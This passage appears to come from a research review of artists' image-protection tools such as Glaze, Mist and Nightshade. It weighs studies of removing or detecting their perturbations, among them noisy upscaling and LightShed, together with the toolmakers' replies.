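In the ImageNet tests, fixed-step perturbations resisted filters better than minimal ones did. The face protections used their full budgets, which were at least as large as the four grey levels allowed in those tests, but simple filters still undid most of their effect. So using the full budget doesn't guarantee that a perturbation will survive filtering. A forger also has an easier job than a classifier's defender, because the forger can filter heavily as long as the face remains recognisable, while the defender has to preserve the detail that separates a thousand classes.

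### Removing style protections

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures by each artist and generated images for ten prompts. For each prompt, five online annotators compared the resulting forgery with one from a model trained on the same artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of answers that preferred the forgery made from protected pictures, so 50% means the protection made no difference.

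The best of their four removal methods, noisy upscaling, adds Gaussian noise to the picture and then runs a diffusion model built to enlarge images. Its median success rate was above 40% against every tool. Glaze's makers had already tested a similar method, which compressed the picture as a JPEG before enlarging it, and had claimed that Glaze resisted it. Hönig and colleagues found that replacing the compression with Gaussian noise made the attack work, because the enlarging model magnifies JPEG artefacts but learned in training to remove Gaussian noise.

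Glaze protected art less well than its original evaluation implied, even when no one tried to remove the perturbations. Hönig and colleagues fine-tuned on Glaze-protected pictures with an ordinary public script, and annotators preferred 30% of the results to those from unprotected art. The researchers calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied at most 10%. Their script differed from the one used in that evaluation mainly in software library, model and settings, none of which an artist can control.

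A rate just above 40% suggests that some protection remained on average. The rate also varied a lot between artists, although each artist's score is based on only 50 answers about style and 50 about quality. Hönig and colleagues report that picking the best of the four methods for each prompt beat the unprotected baseline. That comparison favours the forger, because it uses the best of four attempts but only one attempt for the baseline, but a real forger would have the same advantage.

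### Knowing which pictures are protected

A forger copying a single artist doesn't need a detector. Chen and colleagues point out that the forger may notice stripes or other artefacts in the pictures, or see the fine-tuning fail. The forger can also clean every picture as a precaution. DiffPure took 4.3 seconds per image in their tests, so cleaning 18 pictures would take under a minute and a half.

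For a company training on a billion images, the same treatment would take about 137 years on one graphics card, or 50 days on a thousand. Nightshade is aimed at this kind of training. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) note in *Nightshade* that earlier poisoning attacks typically had to corrupt nearly 20% of the training data. Nightshade needs far fewer poisoned images because it targets individual prompts, and even a huge dataset has relatively few images for any one concept.

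A detector that needs little compute would let a company clean only the protected images. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built one, *LightShed*, by running the public protection tools on their own pictures to generate as many protected examples as they wanted. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how LightShed works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds something from it, learns to output only the perturbation. If the output has enough structure, as measured by its entropy, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the output from it.

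LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and raised no false alarms on clean ones. False alarms would matter less here than in a filter that rejects users' photographs, since at worst one training image would lose some detail. Detection doesn't always hurt the artist, because a company that discards flagged pictures is doing what many artists want. A forger copying one artist, however, would clean the pictures and use them.

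LightShed's removal step has weaker support than its detection. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) had 15 people compare images from models trained on unprotected cat photographs with images from models trained on Mist-protected ones. When LightShed had cleaned the protected photographs, participants preferred the unprotected version in over 85% of pairs, and Pleimling and colleagues conclude that LightShed fails to remove Mist. But they found no significant difference when the Mist was left in place. Although they could have missed a difference with only about 20 pairs per condition, the pattern suggests that LightShed itself damaged the photographs.

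### What removal does to the picture

In their reply to Hönig and colleagues, Glaze's makers argue that the more of the perturbation noisy upscaling removes, the more of the artist's own detail it removes too. They compare the method to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a diffusion model fill in the holes. They say the damage is worst for faces, textured work and high contrast, and that art with flat colours is easier to clean.

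Pleimling and colleagues cleaned 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings by giving FLUX, a general image-editing model, a short instruction to remove noise. The cleaned pictures differed more from the originals than the protected ones did, by about 27 grey levels RMS compared with about 13 (converted from PSNR).

Cleaning still improved mimicry, so a model can evidently learn a good deal about a style from paintings that have lost detail. An automatic style classifier put Van Gogh among its top three guesses for 1.3% of images from the model trained on protected paintings, and for 74.6% when the paintings were cleaned before training. Even after cleaning, it ranked him first for only 4.1%. Without a figure for unprotected paintings, it is hard to say whether that low rate was due to the protection or the classifier.

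GPT-4o, OpenAI's image generator, did better still with the cats. Participants found its results more fitting than those from unprotected photographs in over 80% of pairs. This is weak evidence about art, because a model can draw an excellent cat from general knowledge while losing whatever was particular to the photograph. Hönig and colleagues' results for contemporary artists are a better test. *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) had objected that an earlier removal method had little effect on images by artists the model didn't already know. Noisy upscaling had nearly the same success rate for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%).

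### Protection that expects removal

A protection tool could include the remover in its optimisation, as an adaptive attacker does with a filter. Pleimling and colleagues tried this with UnGANable, which protects faces from manipulation. They passed each picture through a diffusion model after every round of optimisation, so the next round started from the cleaned version. Of 17 pictures whose protection they had previously removed, only 17% now stayed protected, and the optimisation stopped improving after four rounds.

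They take this to suggest that resistant perturbations are hard to make. The test may have been too weak to show that, because it cleaned the picture between rounds instead of computing gradients through the cleaning. Attacks on diffusion purifiers did far better with full gradients than with approximate ones. Stronger optimisation might therefore protect more pictures against this remover, but the forger could still switch to another. Pleimling and colleagues suggest putting more of the perturbation into low frequencies, which might help against several removers at once.

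### The makers' replies

Glaze's makers acknowledge that noisy upscaling significantly affected version 1 and somewhat affected version 2.0. Hönig and colleagues tested version 2.0 at its highest setting on one cartoon-style artist. The perturbations were more visible than before, but mimicry was still almost perfect after noisy upscaling. The makers responded in 2024 with version 2.1, which Hönig and colleagues say protects against the specific attacks they described.

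The remaining disagreement is whether imperfect protection is worth having. Glaze's developers compare it to antivirus software and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep getting past them, and say that artists will update the tool and protect their pictures again. In an interview for Keegan (2023), *Meet Nightshade, a Tool Empowering Artists to Fight Back Against AI*, Shawn Shan, one of the developers, said that artists have so little power that anything helps. Hönig and colleagues answer that people who wrongly trust a tool may publish work they would otherwise have kept back.

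The antivirus comparison only partly fits. Unlike an antivirus update, which protects the same computer from then on, a Glaze update does nothing for pictures that a forger already has, and 18 of those may be enough. An update can still help artists whose work nobody has collected yet, or those facing forgers who won't bother to remove the protection. None of these studies measures how many forgers wouldn't bother.

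In mid-2026, the newest version on the Glaze site was still 2.1. Glaze's makers said on the site's explanatory page that cropping, compression, smoothing and added noise don't break it. This is hard to reconcile with Hönig and colleagues' finding that Gaussian noise alone significantly weakened the protections, at least for version 1.1.1. The makers also acknowledged that Glaze is not a permanent solution. They listed IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as the two known attacks, omitting LightShed, and said they keep the code closed to make adaptive attacks harder. Closed code does little against LightShed's approach, which needs only a copy of the program and some pictures to run through it.
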